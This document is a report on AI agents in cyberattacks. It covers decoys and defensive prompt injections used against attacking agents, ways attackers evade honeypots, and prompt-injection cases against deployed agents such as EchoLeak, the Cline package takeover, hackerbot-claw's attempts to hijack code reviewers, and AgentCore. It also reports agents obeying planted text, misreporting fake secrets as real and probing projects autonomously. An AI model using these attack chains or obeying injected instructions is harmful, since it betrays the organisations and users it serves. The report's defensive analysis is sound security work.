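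The 95.9 percent is the share of agents with administrator access in Tracebit's June test that touched a decoy before their first critical action. Half of the agents touched their first decoy in under two minutes. Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* reports a similar test from November, in which ARTEX touched a decoy in all 59 runs, usually within five minutes. Five minutes might be too late against a fast model, since more than half of the October runs without added traps had a success by then.

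In July, agents sometimes completed a smaller theft or gained access to another account before they found the context bomb. The most serious attacks required more exploration, and the agent nearly always reached the decoy before it could complete them. An organisation whose most valuable data is easy to find would benefit less from the decoy.

The location of the trap also matters. Tracebit's agents started with a working key, and its decoys were inside the account that the key opened. Decoys inside an account could not have prevented the password guessing on Taiwan's public government portal. Mantis and CHeaT can put traps on the services an outsider sees first, but these traps won't work if the agent attacks through a script and never reads the replies.

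Agents would probably find decoys less reliably in a real company than in these tests. Tracebit's July account had about 300 resources. A large company may have many thousands, so an agent could find what it needs without coming across a decoy. The tests also had no human operator who might notice that an agent had stopped and restart it with better instructions. The operators of GTG-1002 checked their agent's work at several points, so they might well have noticed and restarted it.

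Tracebit designed the traps, the test accounts and the scoring, and it sells the result. But the university papers Mantis and CHeaT also found large effects, although they used older models that were easier to mislead. Tracebit also reported Astra's success against its traps, and it published the July texts so that others can test them. In July it was still looking to work with customers to learn how well context bombs work in real environments.

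A trap that fails can still be at least as useful to the defender as an ordinary decoy. In the July test, every agent that completed an attack path also set off the alarm.

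## What happens when attackers expect the traps?

In most tests of planted text, nobody had prepared the attacking agent for it, but real attackers can prepare theirs. Tracebit has published the context bombs that stopped most attacks in its tests, so criminals can study them too. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that context bombs work only against agents with guardrails. He predicted that more attackers would use models without guardrails as more people ran models on their own machines.

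Readers of his post disagreed about what would happen next. One expected context bombs to be "very short-lived", because attackers would notice their agents had stopped, check the logs and add filters. Another thought that models without guardrails might be even easier to subvert, for example by getting them to reveal their own secrets. Attackers could also switch to models that are better at resisting injected instructions. Researchers have tested some of these predictions much more than others.

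### Filters and resistant models

The prediction about filters is largely untested. An attacker could easily block the exact texts that Tracebit published, but defenders can reword or disguise theirs. *AttackEval* (2026), a study of prompt injection in general, found that attacks on the strongest models succeeded about 30 percent of the time on average, but 76 percent of the time when disguised. A capable model can decode disguised text that filters often can't.

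A filter doesn't have to catch everything, though. A context bomb is easy to notice because it stops the agent, and an operator who checks the logs can find the text, remove it and start again. Text that sends the agent after a false lead is harder to notice, because the agent keeps working and seems to make progress.

There is much better evidence that newer models resist injection, and some pioneers of defensive injection have already changed their approach. Pasquini and Ateniese helped build Mantis, and Reworr helped build Palisade Research's honeypot. In 2026 all three worked on decoys designed to function without injection.

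The most resistant models are mostly closed, though, so an attacker who wants one usually has to accept its developer's supervision.

### Models without guardrails

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can edit its parameters to make refusals less likely, a procedure called abliteration. *Guardrails Under Test*, a CTC at West Point article on terrorist misuse of AI, reports that abliterated models had almost no guardrails left in a pilot test. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that criminals increasingly build malicious services on uncensored models. Sophos found messages promoting an uncensored version of Qwen 3.5, a Chinese open-weight model, in leaked chats from the ransomware group The Gentlemen.

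Abliterated models can carry out real attacks. In *I Asked 100 Agents to Hack Me*, Shankar (2026) ran about 100 agents on such models for five hours. The agents broke into five of Shankar's own online accounts, three through software flaws and two by guessing passwords. They found no zero-days in other companies' software and did not get into the most important accounts, such as email and banking.

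Tracebit's *Context Bombs Against Abliterated AI Models* describes a test of Schneier's objection from September 2026. The company tried its July context bombs on Qwen3.8-27B and on a version abliterated by another developer, Blackfrost AI. They stopped neither model, so the test doesn't show that abliteration defeats context bombs. Tracebit had designed them to trigger checks on a model provider's servers, and anyone who hosts their own copy of a model can leave those checks out. Schneier's objection may therefore apply to self-hosted models generally, including those that still refuse some requests.

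Tracebit then tried an ordinary prompt injection that told the agent to stop, and it halted both versions in initial tests. That supports part of the reader's reply to Schneier, since planted text still misled a model without guardrails. But it doesn't show that such models are easier to mislead, because the same text stopped the unmodified model. *AttackEval* found success rates near 100 percent against models with little safety training, but those models were small and may have been easy to mislead for other reasons.

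Abliteration may also make a model worse at hacking. In 82 runs in Tracebit's test cloud account, the abliterated builds gained administrator access 2.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.5 percent for the original. They also took more than twice as long to reach their first critical action. That works out to one success in 43 runs against eight in 39, so the comparison rests on only nine successes. Blackfrost's version came with its own standing instructions, and Tracebit says it can't attribute the gap to abliteration alone.

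### Can agents avoid honeypots?

Attackers can also try to keep their agents away from traps. In *Rouxii* (2026), Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis prepared a penetration-testing agent for deception. It correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97 percent of cases, compared with 19 percent without the preparation. Pasquini and colleagues also cite a study by Xie and colleagues in which attack agents could skip machines they suspected of being honeypots.

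In *Honeyval* (2026), a study of honeypots that pose as web servers, agents nearly always recognised the decoys that followed fixed rules, but those that used a language model to write their replies largely fooled them. The agents also spent about 2.6 times as long, on average, interacting with the model-driven decoys. A decoy password in a company's real cloud account should be even harder to recognise, because everything around it is genuine.

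Suspicion can hurt attackers too. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa study, in which professional hackers spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network. Some faced decoys, some got only a warning about possible deception, and others got both or neither. In *Rouxii*'s summary of the results for the 130 participants, a warning alone made them work harder and get less far, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys. Tracebit saw a similar reaction when it warned its agents in June.

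Rouxii's preparation helped the agent identify honeypots, perhaps because it was specific to them, unlike the vague warnings in those two studies. The preparation's value to an attacker also depends on how often the agent mistakes a real system for a honeypot and skips it.

### Agents that recognise a trap and attack it anyway

An agent may also recognise a trap and fail to avoid it. *Hacking the Hackers* tested 21 models on 174 snapshots of computer systems, such as file listings and web server replies. The models had to mark what they would attack and what looked like a trap. They marked traps for attack 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for human testers. Even when a model identified a trap in its reasoning, it marked the trap for attack 73 percent of the time.

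Models that recognised more traps were no better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the trap in 98 percent of cases and took the bait in 73 percent. Llama 4 Maverick mentioned it in 10 percent and took the bait in 68 percent.

The models were also better than people at finding real vulnerabilities. Decoys made human testers 22 percent less likely to target a real weakness, but had no clear effect on whether the models did. Horizon3.ai concluded that defenders should use decoys to detect AI attackers but should not rely on them to protect the real target.

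In this study, marking a trap had no consequences for the model, whereas touching one during an intrusion can end the attack. The blogger hrbrmstr points out in *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (2026) that the models answered in a single turn, with no tools or memory. hrbrmstr also notes a conflict with Tracebit's June test, in which suspicion held agents back. The results may differ because an agent in a long attack can spend time checking its suspicions or give up early, while a model answering one question can do neither.

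### Decoys that adapt to the attack

Some decoys give the agent false information instead of injected instructions. *AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) puts a fake web endpoint, an address where a program accepts requests, beside a real one with a genuine flaw. Ordinary users have no reason to visit the fake. When an agent sends it a request, a language model writes a reply that fits both the real application and the agent's earlier requests. If the agent keeps probing, the replies become more promising. Eventually a reply requests the agent's key to its AI service, as if the attack required it.

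The researchers tried this on eight publicly available penetration-testing agents, each with two models and three runs per model. With no defence, the agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs (95.8 percent). That fell to 44 runs with a decoy that always gave the same reply, and to 38 (79.2 percent) with AgentTrap. AgentTrap also captured the agent's key in nine runs (18.8 percent).

Most of this effect came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent. They revealed all nine keys and accounted for six of the drop of eight successes. Four other agents succeeded in every run with or without AgentTrap. One of them was PentAGI, which attackers have used in real campaigns.

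CAI fell for the trap even though its instructions tell the model to check a target's replies for malicious content. The three agents that ran on Claude models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Another agent, Strix, protected its key by running its hacking tools in an isolated environment that couldn't access the key. Asking for a key is close to prompt injection, so AgentTrap may become less effective as models get better at resisting injection.

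In *AgentSnare* (2026), Ruoyu Wang and colleagues went further by adding fake files and services in response to what the agent had already done. None of the four attacker models exploited any of the 15 real flaws in the test. When the agents tried to submit evidence of success, it came from a decoy about 90 percent of the time. This result is much stronger than AgentTrap's, but the two studies used different agents and targets. In both, the agent could still reach the real flaw, so the defence depended on the agent pursuing the decoy instead.

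### Moving the attacker to a copy

Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tried to remove that dependence by cutting a confirmed attacker off from the real application. Their system works in three steps:

1. Before any attack, a model reads the application's code and lists up to ten places that an attacker is likely to try. Another model uses the list to plan fake pages and credentials.
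2. A router sends visitors to the real application until one of them uses a fake credential, opens a fake page or attacks one of the most likely places on the list.
3. From that request on, the router sends everything from that visitor to an isolated copy of the application with a fake secret in it. If the attacker then finds a working exploit, it works only on the copy.

As early as 2005, researchers proposed moving suspicious visitors to a copy. Roh and colleagues later used models to plan the lures and tested the setup against AI attackers, including ARTEX.

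| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised without the defence | With the defence | Exploit worked on the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40, used while designing the defence | 26 | 5 | Not recorded |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | The same 40 | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| ARTEX with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 | 12 |

In the second row, only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid, mainly because the agent used a forbidden web tool in seven of the other nine. None of those seven compromised the real application either. ARTEX often developed a working exploit and used it on the copy, as the last column shows. A more elaborate version, in which a model added new lures during the attack, cut Opus's successes from five to one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

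The router typically identified ARTEX within half a minute, after five or six requests. It could do this without a correct prediction of the flaw. On the original 40 tasks, the model that read the code listed the vulnerable part of the application in only 22 of 39 plans. In six of the valid runs, the model had missed a flaw that ARTEX could exploit when there was no defence, but each time ARTEX touched a lure or attacked another listed place first.

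The attack reports also show ARTEX acting on false information despite its suspicions. Across both versions of the defence, it reported a planted secret as genuine on 30 of 120 tasks, 20 times without a working exploit. ARTEX called something a decoy in its report in ten runs, and in five of those it still presented another planted secret as real. In one case, it worked out from a failed login that a leaked password was fake, then reported a fake key from the same file. Opus never submitted a planted secret in 80 runs.

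Both attackers had instructions to be sceptical of conveniently placed shortcuts and verify them, so the defence has passed a mild test against agents that expect deception. Nobody has tested it against an agent prepared as specifically as Rouxii. The defence also depends on the router recognising the same attacker from one request to the next. That was easy in the experiments, where the attacker had a separate connection, but it would be harder on the internet.

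The researchers also did not compare moving the attacker to a copy of the application with blocking it. Once the router has identified an attacker, refusing all its requests might protect the application just as well. The copy lets the defender study the exploit, and it may keep the attacker from realising that anything is wrong. But a legitimate user whom the router misclassified would be stuck in a fake application. This never happened to an automated visitor that followed ordinary links in 117 runs, but real users also log in, search and upload files.

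### Decoys compared with fixing the flaw

*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) compares a system with decoys to one with the same fixes but no decoys, a comparison most studies of decoys lack. In an early trial, one page on the target leaked a real access key, and there were decoys elsewhere. A small model ignored every decoy, found the real key and exported the protected records in six requests. The same thing happened with both kinds of decoy tested, though each was tested in only one session.

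Ghifiardi then put the decoy where the leak had been. An even smaller model attacked three versions of the system, 20 times each:

| Version | Sessions in which the agent stole records | Sessions in which the system cut off the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Page leaks a real key | 20 of 20 | 0 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 |
| Page offers a decoy key | 0 of 20 | 19 |

All of the prevention came from removing the leak. The decoy key only helped the defender notice the agent and lock it out. In a separate trial on Google's cloud service, an alert from a decoy login led to a block within about 0.3 seconds, without interrupting a legitimate client.

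The comparison couldn't have shown any extra protection from the decoy, because fixing the leak had already cut the thefts to zero. It supports fixing known flaws before planting decoys, but it provides little evidence about decoys on a system with a flaw its owner doesn't know about, as in the Gingerbread House experiments.

Nearly all of Tracebit's test agents touched a decoy, but they had instructions to explore everything, while Ghifiardi's had one goal and found a quick way to reach it. A defender would therefore do better to put decoys where an attacker has to look, such as where a password would normally be.

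### Which traps should last longer?

Defensive injection and plain decoys make different assumptions about the attacker's model.

| Trap | Assumption | How it fared in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a forbidden subject | The model or its provider enforces guardrails on that subject | Stopped most attacks by models used through providers; failed on both versions of Qwen |
| Injected instruction | The model obeys text from its target | Stopped both versions of Qwen; the strongest models usually resist injection |
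| False information | The model believes its target's replies | Worked very well in AgentSnare but much less well in AgentTrap |
| Decoy that triggers a block or a move to a copy | The agent touches the decoy before it reaches a real flaw | ARTEX never compromised the real application; a small model bypassed decoys placed beside a real leak |

Traps that use text on a forbidden subject will probably lose their value first, because an attacker can avoid the guardrails by switching models or hosting one privately. Injected instructions don't depend on guardrails, but they will work less often as developers train models to resist them.

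Plain decoys should stay effective longer because a fake password can look exactly like a real one. An attack agent has to try it to find out whether it works, and that raises the alarm. The agent can avoid this by not trying any passwords, but then it can't use the real ones either.

False information that has to keep fooling the agent is less reliable than a decoy that triggers an automatic block, which only has to fool the agent once. ARTEX became suspicious when replies contradicted one another. Tracebit found more capable models harder to deceive, and they will probably notice more contradictions.

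Decoys may also become less reliable as organisations run more agents of their own, because those agents can trigger them by mistake. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, a lawful agent that already had the correct key found the decoy key, used it instead and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating a touched decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding with something easy to undo, such as the 15-minute block in these experiments.

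## How do attackers use prompt injection against the agents organisations run?

Email assistants, coding agents and agents that sort security alerts all have to read text from outsiders, so attackers can plant instructions in that text, just as targets do against attackers' agents. Researchers have repeatedly shown that planted instructions can make an agent leak private data or give an outsider control of a system. Documented attacks are rarer, and in the best-known ones the planted text either failed or was only the first step of a longer attack.

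### Three conditions that make an injection costly

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, says an outsider can steal data through an agent that meets three conditions: it can read private data, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and it can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one condition prevents the theft, though the agent may still produce a wrong answer.

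Links and images can be an easily overlooked way for attackers to steal private data. If an assistant can display either, an attacker can plant text that instructs it to put the data into the link or image's web address. A request to that address then sends the data to the attacker's server.

An agent that can run commands, delete files or publish software can also do damage without sending data out. In the cases below, what the agent can do therefore matters as much as whether it can send data.

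EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, met all three of Willison's conditions. Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents, and an outsider could add to that material by sending an email. Aim Labs researchers showed that one email could make Copilot leak private data without anyone clicking anything. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* explains that the attack had to get past several protections in turn, including Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its removal of outside links.

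Aim Labs reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reports no evidence that anyone used it maliciously. EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, though it is often called a "real-world" exploit because it worked on a widely used product.

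### The Cline package

Attackers can easily plant text in open-source software projects. On GitHub, anyone can file an "issue", such as a bug report, or a "pull request", which proposes a change to the code. Many projects now use an agent to sort issues or review changes. Microsoft (2026) describes a pattern in which outsiders' text goes into the model's prompt and the surrounding software acts on the model's output.

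Cline, an open-source coding tool, added such an agent in December 2025. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, found that an outsider could use it to take over Cline's releases, and described how in *Clinejection*, published under the name adnanthekhan:

1. The attacker files an issue with instructions in its title. Cline's software pastes the title into the agent's prompt.
2. The agent follows the instructions and installs a program of the attacker's choice on the temporary machine where it runs.
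3. That machine has no permission to change Cline's code, but it shares a store of saved files with the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version. The attacker's program replaces some of those files.
4. The nightly job loads the altered files, which steal the keys for publishing new versions of Cline.

Khan demonstrated the first two steps on a copy of the project. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, obeyed in every test. He reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no answer despite several reminders, and disclosed it publicly on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its keys, but admits in its *Post-mortem* that it deleted the wrong one and left a stolen key working.

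On 17 February someone used that key to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program. Anyone who downloaded the altered version also had OpenClaw, an open-source agent, installed on their computer. The altered version was available for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Cline says that OpenClaw is harmless in itself and that the attacker took no user data.

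This attack was real and probably began with prompt injection, but the public evidence doesn't prove that it did. Khan saw signs of tampering in nightly jobs from 31 January onwards, and called the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but couldn't confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes further and concludes that the attacker found Khan's public test before he announced it, and reused it. Cline's own account explains how an attacker could have got the key but doesn't show the malicious issue.

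### When an attack agent tried to inject other agents

Between 21 February and 2 March 2026, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw attacked at least seven software projects. It described itself as an autonomous research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. *hackerbot-claw*, an analysis from the security company StepSecurity (Sharma, 2026), reports that the account tried to make one project's code reviewer act against the project.

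The reviewer was Claude Code, which loads a file of standing instructions for each project. The attacker proposed a change that replaced this file with friendly-sounding instructions to alter a document, save the change and post a false approval. The project's software loaded the attacker's version as if it were the real one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the injection, refused to follow it, and warned the project's maintainers. A second version, disguised as ordinary review policy, also failed.

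If the model had followed the injected instructions, the reviewer's tools would have limited the damage, because they only let it read the proposed change and post comments, not edit files. It could still have posted the false approval, and a maintainer who trusted it might have accepted the attacker's change.

The same account filed two issues aimed at an agent that sorts bug reports for Datadog, a monitoring company. *When an AI agent came knocking* (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper) reports that the planted text contained instructions to relabel every open issue and to edit the file that lists who is responsible for the code. It also mentioned specific safeguards in the agent's own instructions, which the attacker had evidently read. The agent ignored both attempts.

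Hackerbot-claw gained much more from ordinary flaws than from prompt injection. At Trivy, a widely used vulnerability scanner, it exploited a badly configured workflow and stole an access key. Someone then used the key to make the project private and delete years of releases. At Datadog, hackerbot-claw ran a command by exploiting a flaw in how a workflow handled file names, and added a harmless change on a separate branch.

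These refusals are encouraging, but hackerbot-claw's instructions to Datadog's agent were blatant. They told it to ignore all earlier rules and write a story about the attacker. Khan succeeded with text disguised as a routine error message. The models also differed, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results came from the wording.

In June 2026 the researcher RyotaK showed that one malicious GitHub issue could make Claude Code's GitHub add-on expose the credentials for changing a public project's code. According to eSecurity Planet's *Claude Code GitHub Actions Flaw Created Supply Chain Attack Risk*, an attacker could at worst have put malicious code into the add-on itself and reached the projects that use it. Hamsen and colleagues counted more than 10,000 public workflows with this add-on. Vazquez-Elsayed (2026), in *AI Agent Prompt Injection in GitHub Actions*, reports that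 Anthropic fixed the flaw within four days.

### Cases since July 2026

In October 2026 the security company Zenity demonstrated an attack on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service companies use to run their own agents (Eswar, *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Flaw Allowed Attackers to Hijack AI Agents*, 2026). According to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), planted text made one public agent reveal its temporary cloud credentials, which by default gave access to every other agent in the same account and region. The researchers could read private conversations, copy the agents' code and alter their long-term memory, so an agent might stay hijacked after the planted text was gone.

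The most striking real use came from a cloud provider rather than a criminal. In early December, a developer found that Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool was returning errors with instructions for the AI agent running it. The instructions were to provide the user's login name and internet address, along with the agent's model, its task and the rules it was following. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company called this a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse.

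In this report's terms, that was a defensive prompt injection that hit a customer. Alibaba Cloud said a high rate of requests had triggered it, but the developer later got the same response to a single request. He supplied none of the information, and there is no sign that any agent did. One other user tried and failed to reproduce the behaviour. The company has promised to stop using prompts as countermeasures and to act only on conclusive evidence of misuse.

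The table sets the main cases against Willison's conditions, with the power to act added to the third.

| Case | Kind | Outside text | Private data or keys within reach | Way to send data out or act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Demonstration | An email | Company emails and documents | Web addresses containing data |
| Cline | Real attack, probably by injection | An issue title | Publishing keys, through shared files | Running commands |
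| Code reviewer attacked by hackerbot-claw | Real attack, failed | The project's instruction file | A key to the Claude service | Posting comments |
| Datadog's issue sorter | Real attack, failed | Two issues | Nothing sensitive | Sorting issues |
| AgentCore | Demonstration | A prompt to a public agent | Other agents' code, credentials and conversations | Web requests; changing other agents |

Cline's agent had official permission to read the code and write to issues. Those permissions looked fairly safe on their own, but the shared files gave the agent an indirect route to the publishing keys. An organisation therefore has to check which other systems will trust anything its agent creates or changes.

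### How common are real attempts?

Google searched the public web for known patterns of planted instructions to find out whether attackers were using them. It searched a collection of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month, mainly from static sites such as blogs and forums, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google and the security company Forcepoint both found real examples. A search like this can show that someone planted text, but not that an agent obeyed it. It also doesn't cover private email, and Google left out social media.

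*Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, describes more prompt injections found on web pages. OffSeq's summary of that work, *Web-Based Indirect Prompt Injection Observed in the Wild*, lists 22 techniques for hiding or delivering the injected text. The attackers' aims ranged from minor disruption and better search rankings to destroying data.

Criminals can also buy tools for prompt injection. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes programs that hide instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some calendars add them automatically, and an assistant may summarise one before the employee has accepted it. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus products, did not flag the PDF that Proofpoint examined, because the file contained no malicious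 code.

One of the methods sold for hiding prompt injections is white text on a white background. In a small trial, Wang found that hidden text in a PDF misled agents at least as often as visible text did. An employee who checks how a document looks on screen will miss the hidden text that the agent reads.

An advert for a tool doesn't show that it works. Proofpoint says that most reporting on prompt injection still comes from research rather than observed attacks. It suspects that criminals have had little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. Its account is more credible because Proofpoint sells email security and could profit from exaggerating the threat.

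Some incidents that involve a victim's AI software aren't prompt injection at all:

- **Malware that starts an AI tool.** An intruder who can already run programs on a computer can open the victim's coding agent and type in a request. The intruder is then acting as the user, and training the model to distrust outside text won't help.
- **Compromised AI software.** Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a criminal group called TeamPCP that tampered with AI software packages to get into the networks of organisations that installed them. Some of these attacks led to ransomware and extortion.
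- **A forged click.** Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a demonstration in which one browser extension imitated a user's click and made Claude for Chrome read the user's email. The flaw was that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a person had clicked.

### Text aimed at AI that judges content

Sometimes the attacker only wants the agent to make a wrong decision. Unit 42 found a scam web page with hidden text meant to persuade an AI advert reviewer to approve it. Proofpoint cites this as a real case of criminals using prompt injection.

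Attackers can also put prompt injections in malware. A program can contain text that has no effect when it runs, but a model that examines the file will read that text along with the code. Attackers might use it to claim that the program is a harmless test or to instruct the model to report that it found nothing.

Willison's three conditions don't cover this kind of attack. A model that examines files may have no access to private data, the internet or tools, yet a wrong answer from it can let malware through. Restricting its permissions prevents attackers from using it as a weapon but doesn't make its verdicts reliable. An organisation can reduce the risk by treating the model's verdict as one signal among several, including tests that don't interpret text, such as running the program in isolation and recording what it does.

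### The dilemma of automated defence

Attackers with agents can go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, so defenders want agents that investigate alerts just as quickly. But a security agent has to read material that intruders can write. If someone tries to log in under a false name, the name goes into the log. Intruders can also put text in web requests, file names and emails.

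Planted text could lead an agent that can close alerts to dismiss an alert about a real attack. If the agent can also disconnect machines or suspend accounts, planted text might make it lock out the organisation's own staff. Asking a person to confirm every decision avoids both problems but loses much of the agent's speed.

Datadog uses a model to check nearly 10,000 code changes a week for malicious content, and sends suspicious ones to its security staff. On 27 February the model flagged hackerbot-claw's first change 33 seconds after the attacker submitted it. By then the malicious command had already run, though it failed. The attacker tried again 18 minutes later, and this time the command worked. Datadog merged its fix about 11 hours after the first alert.

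An agent that could suspend the vulnerable workflow on its own might have prevented the second attempt, but it would have given power over the project to a model that reads attackers' code. Datadog's existing rules contained the attack by stopping the hijacked workflow from changing the main code or approving its own changes.

A partial defence is to let the agent raise alarms on its own but not dismiss alarms from other systems, and to limit it to actions that staff can easily undo. Decoy passwords work well with this arrangement because an alert that someone has used one doesn't depend on a model's reading of the evidence. Planted text could still make the agent raise false alarms and waste the staff's time.

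### What filters catch and what they cost

An organisation can also filter text before an agent reads it. Darktrace's *Testing a Prompt injection Attack Against an Enterprise AI Agent* (2026) describes an email with hidden instructions but no malware, malicious links or suspicious sender. In this experiment, which the vendor ran itself, Darktrace's product flagged the email for its unusual language.

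Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested a free filter, prompt-shield, on 8,276 attacks from three public collections. The basic version, which looks for known word patterns, caught about 92 percent of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 percent of the subtler ones. Khan's fake error message looks more like the subtler attacks.

Adding detectors helped with some attacks but caused more false alarms. One detector raised the share of harmless texts that the filter blocked from 0.9 to 3.8 percent, in a set chosen because the wording resembles attacks. If an organisation's agents read 10,000 such texts a week, the number wrongly blocked would rise from 90 to 380. Most office email would cause fewer false alarms, but a security agent mostly reads logs and reports about attacks.

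The same detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none after Munirathinam reworded them with knowledge of how it worked. Earlier studies had broken other published defences in the same way. Munirathinam maintains prompt-shield, so he had no obvious interest in making it look weak.

Putting markers around outside documents, one of the defences that failed in Wang's tests, may also have hindered ordinary work. GPT-4o-mini completed 50 percent of its tasks with the markers and 63 percent without them. The test used only eight runs for each combination of model, route and defence, so the difference may be due to chance.

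### Separating reading from acting

Because filters miss some injections, the safer designs assume that planted text will sometimes mislead the model. Hamsen and colleagues give an example of an agent that labels proposed code changes:

1. An ordinary program saves the title of the change in a file.
2. The model may read that file and write to one other file. It has to answer with one of three categories.
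3. A second ordinary program checks that the answer is one of the three. If it isn't, the process stops.
4. Only then does a separate step, which holds the key to the project, apply the label.

A malicious title could at worst cause a wrong label, because the model never has access to the project key and can't run commands. If the model instead passed a free-written summary to the last step, and another agent acted on that summary, it could contain planted instructions, as happened in Wang's tests with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek.

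This protection makes an agent less flexible. The labelling agent can't ask a bug report's author a question, run the code or suggest a correction, and someone has to decide in advance which answers it can give. These limits matter little for sorting reports but a lot for a coding agent, which people use because it can decide what to do next.

Researchers are trying to keep more of that freedom. Munirathinam's survey of work from 2026 includes DualView, which gives the agent symbols in place of outside content while the user sees the original, and Prismata, which restricts a web agent's tools according to how trustworthy the content is. ClawGuard checks each action against rules the user has confirmed. These designs limit what a misled agent can do, so they don't depend on recognising the hostile text. They can still block useful work if the rules are too strict, or let an attack through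 if they are too loose.

Limiting an agent's permissions helps even where full separation isn't practical. The researchers who studied AgentCore could reach other agents only because the default permissions were so broad. After the attack on its package, Cline decided that any future automation of this kind would have read-only access and could not run commands. It also replaced its long-lived publishing keys with a system that ties each release to a specific version of the code.

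Choosing a more resistant model lowers the risk further, but not enough for an agent that holds credentials for a company's software, because anyone can file an issue and an attacker can keep trying. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that an attacker who made 100 attempts had a 21.7 percent chance of misleading Claude Opus 4.6.

### Human approval and logs

Human approval works best when it is limited to a few serious steps, such as publishing software, paying money or sending files outside the company. Spending one minute on each of Datadog's 10,000 weekly code changes would take about 167 hours, or the full-time work of four people. Reviewers would probably also start approving changes without reading them.

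Approval can also fail for technical reasons. The security company Trail of Bits got around the approval step in three agent platforms and ran its own commands. In the Claude for Chrome demonstration, the danger was greater if the user had turned on a mode that lets the assistant act without asking. The approval has to come from a part of the system that the agent and other programs can't imitate. The person should see the exact action, not just the agent's description, which may repeat the attacker's text.

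After an attack, logs help an organisation find out what happened. Wang recorded every tool call and compared its contents with what the agent had read earlier. This comparison correctly identified the source of the injection in all 22 compromised runs examined. The number of outgoing messages was also a clue, as GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports per compromised run and 0.57 per clean run.

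Wang found no clear warning before the harmful step, so software meant to prevent the harm has to check each action before it runs. The log will also contain the attacker's text, so an organisation that has another agent read the log needs to restrict that agent as well.

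## May a defender strike back through the attacker's agent?

In the United States and Britain, a defender can probably legally plant text in its own decoys to stop an attacker's agent. Using that text to get into the attacker's computer would almost certainly be a crime. No court appears to have ruled on either, so lawyers have to argue from statutes and cases about older kinds of hacking.

| What the planted text does | Example | US law | UK law |
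|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent | A context bomb | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, but the wording leaves more room for a charge |
| Wastes the operator's time and money | Mantis's endless folders | Probably lawful | Probably lawful, with the same doubt |
| Opens the operator's machine to the defender | Mantis's counter-attack | Almost certainly a crime | Almost certainly a crime |

### Stopping the agent

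The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), printed in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. Two of its offences matter most here. One is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The other is knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation.

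A defender who leaves text in a decoy doesn't access the operator's computer, because the agent fetches the text. The CFAA's damage offence is harder to rule out, because the Act defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program or a system, and a stopped agent is arguably an unavailable program. An article in Lawfare argues that the offence's phrase "knowingly causes transmission" should not cover changes defenders make to their own computing environment. That reading would protect most decoys.

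In *Cyber Offense*, Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), two of whom are former federal prosecutors, give a similar rule of thumb: actions inside an organisation's own network are generally permissible, while reaching beyond it carries legal risk. They rate honeypots as low risk and note that a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information lets organisations deploy defensive measures on their own systems.

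Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* is worded more broadly. Under section 3, a person commits an offence if they do an act in relation to a computer, knowing it is unauthorised, and either intend to impair a computer or program or are reckless about doing so. The impairment can be temporary, and causing someone else to do the act also counts. An act is unauthorised if the person is not responsible for the computer and has no consent from anyone who is.

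Whether the defender commits an offence therefore depends largely on which computer the act relates to. The defender is in charge of the decoy, so an act relating to the decoy is no offence. If the act instead relates to the computer running the agent, the defender has no consent and meant to impair a program there. The first reading seems more natural, but British courts do not appear to have chosen between them.

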